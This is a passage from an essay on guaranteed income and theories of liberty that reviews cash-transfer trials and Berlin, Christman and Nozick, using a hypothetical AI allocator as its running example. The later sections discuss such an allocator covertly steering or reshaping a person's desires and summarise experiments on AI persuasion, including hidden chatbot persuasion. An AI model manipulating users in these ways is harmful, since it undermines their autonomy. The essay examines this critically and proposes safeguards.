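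Past governments did not always become more generous when more people needed help. Huber and Stephens report that Denmark, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden all cut unemployment insurance after long periods of high unemployment. But Esping-Andersen observed that, in the years before he wrote, hostility to the welfare state had generally been weakest where spending was highest, because the middle classes received benefits there too. Sweden's later cuts show that middle-class support gives only limited protection, but a dividend that everyone received would probably have more defenders than a benefit for the unemployed.

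The history of welfare states supports regime B, the market with a large dividend, much more directly than regime C, in which an allocator controls production. Welfare states mostly gave people money to spend in shops the state did not own, and paid for it by taxing private firms and their workers. Someone who lost a benefit could look for a job, and voters could remove the government that had taken it away.

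Public health care comes closer to regime C. Britain's National Health Service treats people mainly according to medical need, and most patients pay nothing to see a doctor. Unlike Maria, her British counterpart can change jobs without worrying about her child's treatment. But the health service buys its medicines from private companies and hires staff who can work elsewhere, and its patients may pay for private treatment if they can afford it.

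## Does guaranteed income make people better able to choose and refuse?

Welfare states rarely pay healthy adults who prefer not to take an available job. Experimenters have paid such people for limited periods, and when they choose the recipients at random, they can separate the effect of the money from other differences between people.

The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner have helped evaluate trials of cash payments and guaranteed jobs. In Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), they propose judging such schemes by their effects on recipients' autonomy, recipients' outside options and the public budget. Autonomy here depends on the choices people actually have. An outside option is the best alternative a person has if she leaves a job or another relationship, and it can help her even if she never uses it. If Maria's boss knows she can afford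 to leave, he has a reason to treat her better while she stays. So counting how many recipients quit their jobs can miss much of the benefit.

### What a payment does to a wage bargain

Economists often model wage negotiations with a rule from John Nash. Under this rule, two sides with equal bargaining power agree on the wage that maximises the product of their gains. Suppose Maria's cooking is worth 20 to the restaurant owner, and without the job she would make 4 from odd catering work. At a wage of w, she gains w − 4 and the owner gains 20 − w. The product (w − 4) × (20 − w) is largest when w is 12, which gives each of them a gain of 8.

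Now suppose Maria also receives a payment of 10 whether or not she works. She would have w + 10 with the job and 14 without it, so her gain from the job is still w − 4 and the wage stays at 12. But this assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to her however much she has. Money usually matters more to people who have little of it. Economists often represent this with logarithms, so that doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to her utility. If b is the payment, Maria and the owner then choose the wage that maximises

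(ln(w + b) − ln(4 + b)) × (20 − w)

Without the payment, the wage is about 10.3. Maria would suffer badly if the talks failed, so she settles for less than an even split. With the payment, failure would hurt her less, and the wage rises to about 11.2. The result also depends on the conditions attached to the money:

| Payment to Maria | Wage if every unit of money matters equally | Wage if money matters more to the poor |
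|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10.3 |
| 10 whether or not she works | 12 | 11.2 |
| 10 only if she works | 7 | 3.5 |
| 10 only if she does not work | 17 | 16.9 |

If Maria gets a payment only when she works, she wants the job more, so the owner can pay her less. Kasy and Lehner make this point about the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American benefit for low-paid workers. A payment only for people without jobs raises the wage most, but Maria would then refuse any job where her work was worth less than 14 to the employer.

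An unconditional payment helps Maria refuse bad jobs more than decent ones. Suppose she can earn 4 elsewhere, and one kitchen is so unpleasant that she would work there only if it raised her total income by half. Without the payment, she would accept a wage of 6 there. With a payment of 10, she would have 14 if she worked elsewhere, so she would need 21 in total to work in the kitchen, and its owner would have to pay her 11. If she didn't mind the work, she would take any wage above 4 with or without the payment.

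More realistic models give less definite answers. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) includes the time people spend looking for work and lets them trade wages for better working conditions. In one version of the model, a small payment strengthens workers' bargaining position but a large one weakens it. Someone with plenty of money gains little from more of it while out of work, but in a job she can give up some of her wage for better conditions, so she has more to lose if negotiations fail. Theory alone therefore cannot establish whether guaranteed income would help Maria bargain.

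### A thousand dollars a month

From November 2020 to October 2023, two American non-profit organisations gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month with no conditions. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. All the participants were between 21 and 40 at the start and had fairly low incomes. The larger payment raised the average recipient's household income by about 40 percent. The research group OpenResearch ran the study, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped fund it. He had argued that future technology might make a basic income necessary.

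Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024, revised January 2026) that the payments reduced the share of recipients in work by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They also reported spending less time "with my boss", the only noticeable change in whom they spent time with, though this could be due to chance.

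The fall in work suggests that some people used the money to turn down work they would otherwise have felt obliged to do, though it also costs the government tax revenue. Recipients' spells without a job lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.8 months. Recipients were more likely to have applied for a job recently, but they sent fewer applications. They were also more likely to insist on meaningful work or flexible hours. These signs of choosiness are weak, because the researchers tested so many outcomes that a few would probably have changed by chance.

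Vivalt and colleagues examined 35 aspects of recipients' job quality, including pay, security and fair treatment by bosses, and found no overall improvement. They could rule out an average pay rise of more than 58 cents an hour. This counts against the idea that individuals can turn a payment into better terms at work. But a restaurant that advertises a fixed wage has no reason to raise it for the one applicant in a hundred who is in a trial. Employers might respond differently if every applicant could afford to refuse the job.

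Recipients also rarely made the kind of change that Maria hopes to make. More of them had an idea for a business or expected to start one, but the payments did not clearly increase the number who started one. In the comparison group, 12 percent moved to a different labour market, and the share among recipients was 1.8 percentage points higher. There was no significant change in marriage or divorce, although early analyses of American income experiments in the 1970s had suggested that cash helped break up marriages. Marriage and divorce figures would not show whether some people gained a better position within a relationship without leaving it.

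Recipients reported greater wellbeing in the first year, but the difference disappeared in the second. As Sen argued, though, how satisfied people feel is a poor guide to how free they are, and recipients still had an extra $1,000 a month to spend as they liked in the third year.

### Twelve hundred euros for one person

A German trial had more encouraging results. More than two million people applied, and 107 of them received €1,200 a month, tax-free, for three years from 2021. The researchers compared them with 1,580 similar applicants. Everyone in the study was between 21 and 40, lived alone and had a modest income, and nearly all had jobs.

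Bernhard and colleagues found no fall in employment, and a revised version of their paper, *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2026), also reports none. However, the trial was too small to rule out changes of less than about five percentage points, so it could have missed a fall as large as the American one, which was 4.1 points. German recipients also reported working about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, much like the Americans, although this difference could be due to chance. The two trials' results on work therefore differ less than their headlines suggest.

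German recipients showed little sign of demanding more from employers. They said they would accept a new job for about €2,424 a month after tax, while the comparison group asked for €2,497, a difference too small to be meaningful. Both groups said they would quit after a pay cut of about 11 percent. Recipients applied for fewer other jobs, about 1 every six months compared with 1.5 in the comparison group, perhaps because they felt less need to escape their current jobs.

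The payments had a much clearer effect on how people felt about their lives. In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) found that recipients rated their autonomy 0.32 standard deviations higher than the comparison group did during the three years of payments. That difference would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to above about 63 percent of it. When recipients described the money's effect in their own words, 72 percent mentioned greater financial security, 25 percent mentioned greater freedom of choice, and only 8 percent said it had made no difference.

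Recipients also saved more than a third of the money, gave 7 to 8 percent of it to other people or charities, and spent 1.3 hours more a week with friends. They became more satisfied with their work, but only in the second half of the trial. A combined measure of mental health and wellbeing rose by 0.38 standard deviations during the payments and was still 0.36 higher 18 months after they ended. Satisfaction with income faded once the payments stopped. Bohmann and colleagues think the other gains lasted because people had built up savings and better habits.

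Most of this evidence is self-reported, so recipients' gratitude or the comparison group's disappointment may have skewed the answers. Bohmann and colleagues consider these explanations unlikely. The effect also persisted 18 months after the payments ended, when gratitude would probably have faded. Enthusiasm for basic income cannot explain the difference, since the comparison group was at least as enthusiastic at the start.

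### Why the two trials differ

Bohmann and colleagues think the main reason is that each German recipient controlled the whole payment. The average American recipient lived in a household of three, so the $1,000 may have gone on things the whole family needed. The German payment also covered more of the cost of living. At €1,200, it was close to the poverty line for someone living alone, whereas $1,000 was only about half the American poverty line for a family of three. Widerquist's power to say no requires enough to live on without a job. The German payment came close to that, but for most families the American payment did not.

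Germans also had more security than Americans before the trials began. Nearly all Germans have health insurance whether or not they work, and their employers cannot dismiss them as easily as American employers can. An American might need the extra money for a medical bill or to get through a month without shifts, while a German could spend it on a trip with friends. If this explanation is right, cash does more for people's freedom where other institutions already secure the basics. That would support giving everyone health care as well as a dividend.

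These explanations are plausible, but the trials cannot separate them because the Americans were poorer than the Germans, more of them had children, and far fewer had jobs when the payments began. A trial that gave the same sum to single people and families in one country would show how much sharing the money matters. The German results show that a large personal payment can increase people's sense of control over their lives, at least among young adults who live alone and have jobs.

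### Other trials of cash

Few American trials can settle these questions. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a review by the free-market think tank American Enterprise Institute, counted 122 trials between 2017 and 2025, which together paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Only 30 both chose recipients at random and published results on employment. On average, these 30 trials increased the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points, but individual results ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20.

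Small samples probably explain much of this spread. Half of the 30 trials had 151 recipients or fewer, and the average trial lost contact with 37 percent of its participants. The four largest, which include OpenResearch's, reduced employment by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Corinth and Mayhew also point out that all the trials took place at least partly during the pandemic or its aftermath, when other government payments, unemployment and prices were changing quickly. The large trials are better evidence than the overall average, and they suggest that a modest number of people work less when they can afford to.

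In 2017 and 2018, the Finnish government gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, about the same as their basic unemployment benefit. They did not have to look for work, and they could keep the money if they found a job, so the trial mainly removed conditions instead of making people richer. Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen (2022) found that it had no significant effect on employment in the first year. Recipients reported better wellbeing than a comparison group, though fewer than a third of recipients answered the survey.

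### When everyone nearby is eligible

A trial that pays scattered individuals cannot show how employers behave when all their workers have a better alternative to their jobs. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly is paying every adult in some villages about $22.50 a month for 12 years. Adults in other villages received the same monthly payments for two years, or a lump sum of about $500. The study covers 14,474 households in 295 villages, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*.

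After nearly two years, people in the villages promised long-term payments worked as many hours as before, but they had moved from working for wages to working for themselves. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of non-farm businesses rose by 25 percent and that their net revenue nearly doubled. Workers from outside the villages seem to have taken the farm jobs that villagers left. Wages in farming and construction rose, and so did the lowest wage that people said they would accept for a public works job.

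This is some of the best evidence that guaranteed income helps people refuse poorly paid work. Wages may have risen partly because money from abroad increased local spending, and therefore the demand for workers. But the lowest wage people would accept also rose, as one would expect if they felt less need to take whatever job came along.

The comparison between villages shows why a lasting promise of payments matters. By the time of the survey, all three groups had received roughly the same amount of money, but the villages with ten more years of payments to come had started more businesses than those whose payments were about to stop. That difference could be due to chance. For starting businesses, lump sums worked at least as well as the long commitment, because people could buy what they needed at once, but lump sums improved mental health less. Someone who had spent her lump sum on a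 shop had no further payments to rely on if the shop failed.

Banerjee and colleagues found no clear rise in consumer prices, but villagers' estimates of their land's value rose by more than the money they had received. Some of this increase came from new buildings and other improvements, and some probably reflected a belief that the same land would now sell for more. The villagers gained because they owned the land, but in regime B, a market with a large dividend, the gain might go to Maria's landlord instead.

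Mincome, an older experiment in a rich country, Canada, offered a guaranteed income to a whole town. For about three years in the 1970s, anyone in Dauphin, Manitoba, could claim it if their own income was low enough. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar a family earned. Many families earned too much to receive anything, but they knew they could claim it if someone lost a job or quit.

David Calnitsky's *The Employer Response to the Guaranteed Annual Income* (2020) uses a survey of local firms from the time to test the fear that such a scheme would let employers pay less because the government was topping up their workers' incomes. Dauphin's firms instead raised the wages they offered, compared with firms in similar towns without the scheme. This fits the bargaining model when money matters more to the poor, and it is evidence that employers respond when many workers gain an alternative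 at once. But the study covers only one small town, and a payment that shrinks as earnings rise also gives people a reason to work less.

Calnitsky also estimated, with Jonathan Latner, that the scheme reduced the share of people in Dauphin's labour market by about 11 percentage points. They attributed nearly a third of this fall to the whole community being eligible. People may find it easier to turn down a job when their neighbours can do the same and nobody thinks it shameful. If so, trials that pay a few scattered people underestimate how many would refuse work under a universal scheme.

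Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend had no effect on total employment but increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Unlike any trial, the dividend is permanent and almost universal, but at $1,606 in 2019, it was far too little to live on.

### A guaranteed job instead of money

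A government could also improve people's outside options by offering everyone a decent job. In 2020, an Austrian programme began offering such jobs to the long-term unemployed in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, the village Jahoda had studied. Residents qualified after nine months without work, and almost everyone who was offered a job accepted.

Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, compared people who started early with others who had to wait, and compared the town with similar towns. Participants' incomes and wellbeing improved, though their physical health did not. According to the Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief, participants also gained much of what Jahoda thought people get from a job besides pay. Long-term unemployment in the town almost disappeared, and the researchers found no sign that the new jobs replaced existing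 ones. The version accepted for publication, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), estimates that the programme cost €237 a month per participant and raised each participant's income by €102.

People who expected a guaranteed job also reported better wellbeing, higher status and less isolation before they started work. This supports Kasy and Lehner's claim that a reliable alternative can help people even before they use it.

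A job guarantee and a cash income give people different kinds of freedom. If Maria's boss treated her badly, she could leave for a public job with decent pay, so he would have to offer her something at least as good to keep her. But she would still have to work for someone, and she could not spend that time planning her restaurant. Cash would let her refuse every job, but it would not provide her with colleagues. Kasy and Lehner therefore see the two policies as complements, with basic income for everyone and guaranteed jobs for people who want work but cannot find it. Under full automation, production would no longer require guaranteed jobs, so they could easily become work done for appearances.

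### Beyond the reach of a trial

People in a three-year trial know that the money will stop. A 30-year-old who leaves her career for three years must consider what employers will think of the gap. In the final year, the OpenResearch recipients searched harder for work, and the difference in employment between them and the comparison group seemed to narrow. A permanent income might let people make larger changes, such as moving to a cheap village to paint, or having a child without first finding a secure job. Baby's First Years, one of the longest American trials, pays new mothers $333 a month for about six years. Its researchers found no effect on the mothers' employment, but the payments are too small to replace a wage.

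Another limitation of the trials is that charities or distant taxpayers fund them, so researchers see what recipients gain but not what others lose. A national dividend large enough to live on would require much higher taxes or a public share in the profits from machines. It might also change rents, wages and customs in ways that a trial with a few hundred recipients could not. The Kenya and Dauphin trials give some idea of these effects, but neither raised its money mainly by taxing participants.

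Full automation would change the bargain. Suppose a machine could do Maria's work, which was worth 20 to the restaurant in the earlier example, for 5. The owner would pay her no more than 5, and she would still want at least the 4 she could make elsewhere. If money matters more to the poor, her wage would be about 4.49 without the payment and 4.50 with it, a gain of about 0.01 instead of 0.9. If the machine cost 3, there would be no wage they could both accept.

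The payment would then give Maria an income, and perhaps a way to leave a husband or a landlord, but it would hardly help her bargain with employers. Most trials studied people who could choose between a payment and a job, so we cannot learn from them how people would feel if the payment was all they had.

No trial has tested an AI provider either. The organisers set the amount in advance, paid it automatically, and otherwise only asked people to fill in questionnaires. An allocator in regime C would make many more decisions about each person, because it would control the homes, tools and premises people wanted. The trials therefore support the Release premise for cash payments, which regime B would provide. The German recipients could spend their €1,200 a month without asking permission, so their greater sense of autonomy is poor evidence of how Maria would feel if she had to ask the allocator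 for a kitchen.

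## Can positive liberty justify coercing people for their own good?

Suppose Maria asks the allocator for a kitchen and it refuses because it predicts that running a restaurant would make her miserable. The prediction may be right. But suppose the allocator's designers then claim that she has lost no freedom, because the real Maria, the one who thinks clearly about her life, doesn't want a restaurant. Berlin wrote much of *Two Concepts of Liberty* against claims of this kind, which start from the ideal of positive liberty.

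### From self-mastery to obedience

The wish to be one's own master seemed to Berlin a decent one. He described how philosophers and politicians had turned it into a case for obedience:

1. To be free is to be one's own master.
2. People can be slaves to their own passions as well as to other people. So each person has a self that ought to rule, usually called reason, and an impulsive self that needs ruling.
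3. The self that ought to rule is the real one. Whatever it wants is what the person really wants, even if she doesn't know it.
4. Some larger group or wiser authority knows what her real self wants.
5. So when the authority forces her to do it, it carries out her own will, and she is free.

Berlin found two ways of reaching the fourth step. Some thinkers treated the real self as part of a nation, church or class, whose will then counted as the will of all its members. Others argued that if each moral question has one right answer, as a sum does, everyone who reasons well will reach it, so it hardly matters who does the reasoning. Even Kant, who called paternalism the greatest despotism imaginable, held that a law takes away none of my rational freedom if I would approve it as a rational being. Legislators cannot consult everybody, so they consult their own reason and conclude that anyone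 who objects is not yet rational. Fichte, a German philosopher who began as an individualist, later called compulsion a kind of education.

Berlin thought coercing someone for her own good was sometimes justified and could even enlarge her liberty. He objected to treating what she would choose if she were different as what she actually chooses, which he called a "monstrous impersonation". If Maria's sister takes her car keys after a party, she interferes with Maria and is probably right to. But if she claims that Maria's real self handed over the keys, she implies that Maria has nothing to complain about, and she could make the same claim about anything else she forced on Maria.

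This matters for the Balance premise, which weighs the freedom people gain under an allocator against the freedom they lose. Berlin wrote that "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed". If the allocator forces a benefit on Maria, she may become healthier or happier, but the force still counts as a loss of freedom.

### A slide rather than a proof

Berlin called the steps from valuing self-mastery to defending dictators "historically and psychologically intelligible" even where they were not logically valid. He never said that everyone who values self-mastery must take them. A smoker who wants to quit can recognize that her desires conflict and still regard both as her own, so she need not take the further step of identifying her real self with only one of them.

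Berlin also admitted that people could play the same trick with negative liberty, by declaring that the self nobody may interfere with is the "real" one, but he replied that the picture of a person divided against herself had historically made the trick easier. That history is a good reason to be suspicious when a ruler talks about people's real selves, but it does not refute the ideal of self-mastery. *What (If Anything) is Wrong with Positive Liberty?* concludes that Berlin's worries are reasonable for any concept of liberty and do not count against positive liberty in particular.

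Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism gives him a stronger argument, at least against thinkers who rely on reason. He held that people have many ultimate ends, that some of these conflict in principle, and that no formula can rank them all. Suppose Maria wants to run a restaurant, which would take up her evenings, and also wants to have supper with her child. Thinking harder won't produce a plan that fully satisfies both wishes. If neither choice is uniquely rational, nobody can work out by reason alone which one her real self must prefer.

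Near the start of his lecture, Berlin observed that where people agree about ends, only questions of means remain, and "experts or machines" can settle those. An allocator could therefore calculate how many of Maria's evenings a restaurant would take, but not how many she ought to give up.

Under pluralism, though, freedom is one value among several, so others will sometimes outweigh it. Berlin accepted compulsory schooling on these grounds.

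Berlin also came to think he had said too little about markets. His lecture had already warned that "freedom for the pike is death for the minnows", and in the introduction to a 1969 collection of his essays he wrote that unrestricted laissez-faire had led to brutal violations of negative liberty itself. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, in an essay published by Mises Daily, called it self-contradictory to say that laissez-faire could injure personal liberty, and accused Berlin of replacing negative liberty with power or wealth. Rothbard's charge holds only if enforcing property rights can never reduce anyone's freedom, which Cohen disputed. Berlin did not withdraw his warning about positive liberty, but after 1969 nobody could fairly use it to defend regime A, the market without a guaranteed income.

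### Who is free, and from what?

In *Negative and Positive Freedom* (1967), the American philosopher Gerald MacCallum denied that there are two concepts of liberty. He argued that every claim about freedom has the same three parts: x is free from y to do or become z. For example, Maria (x) might be free to open a restaurant (z) without a landlord's refusal (y) stopping her. On this view, people who seem to disagree about what freedom means really disagree about what can count as x, y and z. A defender of negative liberty counts only other people's interference as y, while a defender of positive liberty may also count fear or addiction.

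The formula makes the slide easier to notice. Someone who says that the allocator's refusal sets Maria free has changed x from the actual Maria to a rational Maria who never asked for a kitchen. But the formula does not rule out this change, since a believer in real selves can fill it in too. Skinner, in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, also doubts that the formula covers every idea of freedom. For some defenders of positive liberty, freedom is a way of living that a person has achieved, and removing obstacles is only a means to it.

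Like Sen, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought that counting options was a poor measure of freedom. In his 1979 essay *What's wrong with negative liberty*, he compared London with Communist Albania, which banned religion but had far fewer traffic lights. Most Londoners met a red light every day and many never went to church, so by a count of obstructed actions Albania might have been the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd, because worship matters more to people than driving without a stop.

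Charles Taylor argued that once we judge which actions matter to a person, we have to recognise internal obstacles to her freedom as well as external ones. RSA's *Broken Britain unhappy Britain Charles Taylor to the rescue* (2011) picks out his example of spite. A woman whose spite keeps spoiling a friendship she values would gladly be rid of the spite and feel she had lost nothing. She might also fail to see that spite was the problem. Taylor concluded that a person is not the final authority on whether she is free.

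That conclusion comes very close to Berlin's third step. Taylor tried to stop there, arguing that no official body could have a technique for putting people right, because people differ too much in what fulfils them. *O que há de errado com a liberdade positiva?* ("What is wrong with positive liberty?"), a Portuguese-language article, argues that his account leads to exactly the problems Berlin described. This criticism has more force against an AI allocator than it had in 1979, because a system that studied each person separately would not need one technique for everybody. It might learn from years of Maria's choices that she stays in her job out of fear of her father. If only other people's ignorance protects her from coercion, better prediction will remove that protection.

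### How a desire came about

John Christman, another American philosopher, instead traces inner unfreedom to how people come to hold their values. In *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom* (1991), he imagines a woman whose culture has taught her that wives must serve their husbands, however badly the husbands behave. She moves to a country full of opportunities for women. Her abusive husband tells her she may leave whenever she likes, but she wants to stay. Nobody is restraining her, but Christman thinks defenders of positive liberty are right to call her unfree, because her upbringing never let her weigh her values against reasonable alternatives.

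He proposes four conditions for a desire to be autonomous, meaning that it is the person's own in the sense that matters for freedom:

1. She was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed.
2. She did not resist that development, or would not have resisted it if she had paid attention to it.
3. Nothing that clouds reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress, explains her lack of resistance, unless she autonomously chose to expose herself to it.
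4. Her reflection and the resulting desires are minimally rational.

None of these conditions requires her to want any particular thing. A woman who chose a traditional marriage after thinking about how she came to want one could meet them, while a woman bullied into a career might not. Christman compares this to falling in love, where what matters is how someone feels about the way she came to be in love, even if she would not have chosen the person in advance.

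We may not force people simply because their desires are not autonomous. One evening Christman wanted to sleep but would have preferred to go on working, so his desire to sleep was not autonomous. Keeping him awake still would not have made him freer. Dragging the wife from her home might save her life, but it would not give her the opportunity for reflection that she had missed.

The second condition has a weak spot because it allows for what a person *would* have resisted. An allocator might claim to know that Maria would not have minded its influence if she had noticed it. To keep Christman's test from becoming another impersonation, we have to ask her, at least when we can.

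Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy requires the necessary mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. To show why the range of options matters, he imagines a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to keep him alive. The man can decide when to eat, when to sleep and which ear to scratch, but he has no control over anything important. On this view, guaranteed provision can support autonomy, but nobody can make another person's life autonomous by choosing well for her.

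Raz also thought that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue worthwhile options. A government might therefore subsidise good options and tax bad ones, though it should not imprison people for harming only themselves. Christman names Raz among the recent writers who, in Christman's judgment, had not both worked out positive liberty in detail and answered Berlin. Raz's view leaves a gap, because somebody has to decide which options are worthwhile, and an allocator could withdraw every option it disapproved of while still leaving an adequate range.

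Together, Christman's and Raz's arguments block the inference from the value of positive liberty to coercion in its name. If a desire can be Maria's own whatever its content, her wanting the wrong thing doesn't show that her real self wants something else. And if autonomy requires an actual choice among options, forcing the best option on her cannot make her autonomous. Neither argument rules out every act of coercion for her own good, but together they rule out counting such coercion as a gain in autonomy.

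### An allocator that predicts second thoughts

Suppose that when the allocator predicts someone who asks for a restaurant will regret it, it is right nine times out of ten. If it turned down a hundred such people, it would spare ninety of them a mistake and deprive ten of a restaurant they would have loved. Even the ninety might have preferred to find out for themselves.

How the allocator uses its prediction matters more than how accurate the prediction is. It could provide the kitchen and tell Maria that most people like her give up within two years. It could steer her, for instance by offering a teaching job at once and making her wait six months for the kitchen. Or it could shape what she wants. While helping her child with homework, it might mention now and then how tired restaurant owners look, until she no longer wanted a restaurant.

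When the allocator gives Maria an option and an honest forecast, she gains something she lacked and still makes the decision herself. Berlin's warning does not apply here unless the allocator also removes other options because it is sure she would never take them.

Steering is harder to judge, partly because no allocator could avoid it entirely. Something has to come first on a list, and something has to happen if people don't reply. One test, based on Christman's conditions, is whether Maria could see the influence and whether she would resist it if she did. A week's delay before anyone commits to a large project would probably pass if everyone knew about it, but putting the kitchen on the ninth page of the list, where few people look, would not. So Berlin's warning begins to apply when the allocator acts on its prediction instead of her answer, in a way she can't see or can't easily undo.

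Shaping people's desires goes well past that point. Berlin used it to show that freedom cannot just mean being able to do what one wants. If it did, a tyrant or "hidden persuader" could free people by conditioning them to want only what he had planned for them. Shaping also makes it harder to check predictions about what people want. Once Maria has lost interest in restaurants, the prediction that she didn't really want one looks correct even if it was wrong.

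### How far can AI change minds?

Recent experiments give some idea of how well this could work. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchange messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rate it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among those who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to different groups of humans. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that AI models were also more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements.

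The AI models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. So even open persuasion can bypass a person's judgment if she has no time to check what she reads.

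Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on the people who answered a follow-up survey had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Covert persuasion has proved much weaker than open persuasion so far. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, chosen at random, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. In a yes-or-no vote, the covert effect would be a shift of about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open effect would be about 21 points. The comparison slightly favors open persuasion, because voters gave their opinion straight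 after that conversation, before its effect could fade.

Four in ten of the people who were supposed to receive the hidden arguments never did, although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more of the arguments but were no more persuaded. Users were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to go on using it.

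This is reassuring about chatbots, but an allocator would have advantages that this one lacked. Maria would have to talk to it about the thing it was trying to influence, so it would not need to wait for the subject to come up. In a side experiment closer to her situation, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. That shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. An allocator could also keep trying to persuade people for years, and those who began to distrust it could not switch to a competitor. On the other hand, these experiments measured opinions about public questions, which many people hold loosely, and nobody has shown that an AI can talk someone out of a plan she has cherished since she was twenty.

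### Safeguards and what they cost

Unconditional cash protects Maria from being steered and from having to explain her plans. It also exposes her to other persuaders, since a casino could have an AI as eloquent as the allocator's. A gambler might lose a month's money in an evening and have nothing left for his children. Paying weekly and guaranteeing food and housing separately would limit the damage, but would make part of the provision less flexible.

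She would also need a right to refuse conversations as well as goods. If AI persuades by sheer quantity of argument, being able to end the discussion and just submit a request protects her. But a depressed man might use the same right to send away the carer who would have saved him. John Stuart Mill allowed someone to seize a man about to step onto a collapsing bridge if there was no time to warn him. This exception would rarely justify coercion by an allocator that could warn anyone in a second, though it might cover a man too ill to understand the warning. The case for compulsory vaccination during an epidemic is separate, because it rests on protecting other people and needs no theory about anyone's real self.

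Christman's test supports giving people visible reasons, since Maria cannot reflect on an influence she doesn't know about. She would need a few reasons she could take away and check with an adviser she chose, rather than thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could look for it by comparing the chatbot's answers to the same questions over time. Personal influence would be harder to find, because auditors might have to read private conversations. Openness can also weaken protection from harm, since a gambler who knows which spending pattern triggers a warning can learn to avoid the warning.

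The allocator should not penalise unwise choices. If Maria could lose her flat for ignoring its advice, the advice would be an order. She should be able to open the restaurant, fail, and still have everything the guarantee promised her. Some people would take more risks as a result, and everyone else would bear part of the losses from their mistakes. Maria would not be entitled to a second kitchen straight away, however. If other cooks are waiting, the allocator can send her to the back of the queue, provided it would do the same to a cook whose restaurant had succeeded and who wanted another.

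## Does keeping provision guaranteed require constant interference with free exchange?

Suppose the allocator gives Maria her kitchen and ten tables, and the food is so good that people who can't get a table start offering her things. One brings wine from his own allotment, and another repaints her flat. After a year she has far more than her neighbours, and she wants to use it to hire somebody to run a second kitchen. The allocator can stop these exchanges, take back what she has gained, or give up the distribution it planned.

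Libertarians think every attempt to guarantee people's shares must either interfere constantly with free exchange or give up the guarantee. The classic statement is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a state that only protects people against force, theft and fraud.

### A quarter from each fan

Nozick calls a principle of distribution patterned if it makes people's shares depend on some feature such as need, merit or effort. His own theory is historical, meaning that any distribution is just if people acquired things fairly and then passed them on voluntarily.

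Nozick invites his opponents to start from whichever distribution they think is just, and calls it D1. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star of the time, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. The fans drop their quarters into a box with his name on it. A million people come during the season, so he ends up with $250,000, more than anybody else has. Nozick calls this distribution D2. The fans were entitled to their money under D1 and chose to give some of it to Chamberlain, while people who stayed at home still have what they had before. If D1 was just, it is hard to see why D2 would be unjust.

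To restore D1, somebody would have to stop the fans from paying or take the money from Chamberlain afterwards. Nozick concludes that no pattern can last without "continuous interference with people's lives". Gifts upset patterns just as trade does. If a mother gives part of her share to her daughter, the daughter has more than the pattern allows.

Another of his examples is closer to Maria's case. A man in a socialist society melts down some of his belongings to build a machine. He gives people a weekly philosophy lecture in return for turning its handle, and trades what it makes. He now owns a small factory, though he has stolen nothing. Nozick says a socialist society would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults".

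The argument doesn't assume that Chamberlain deserves his money or that markets are efficient. *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?* (2026) defends it against the objections that he owes society compensation and that the distribution behind his fortune is morally arbitrary. But G. A. Cohen and Thomas Nagel raise more damaging objections, because they question how the exchange affects other people and what the fans owned in the first place.

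### What the fans had to give

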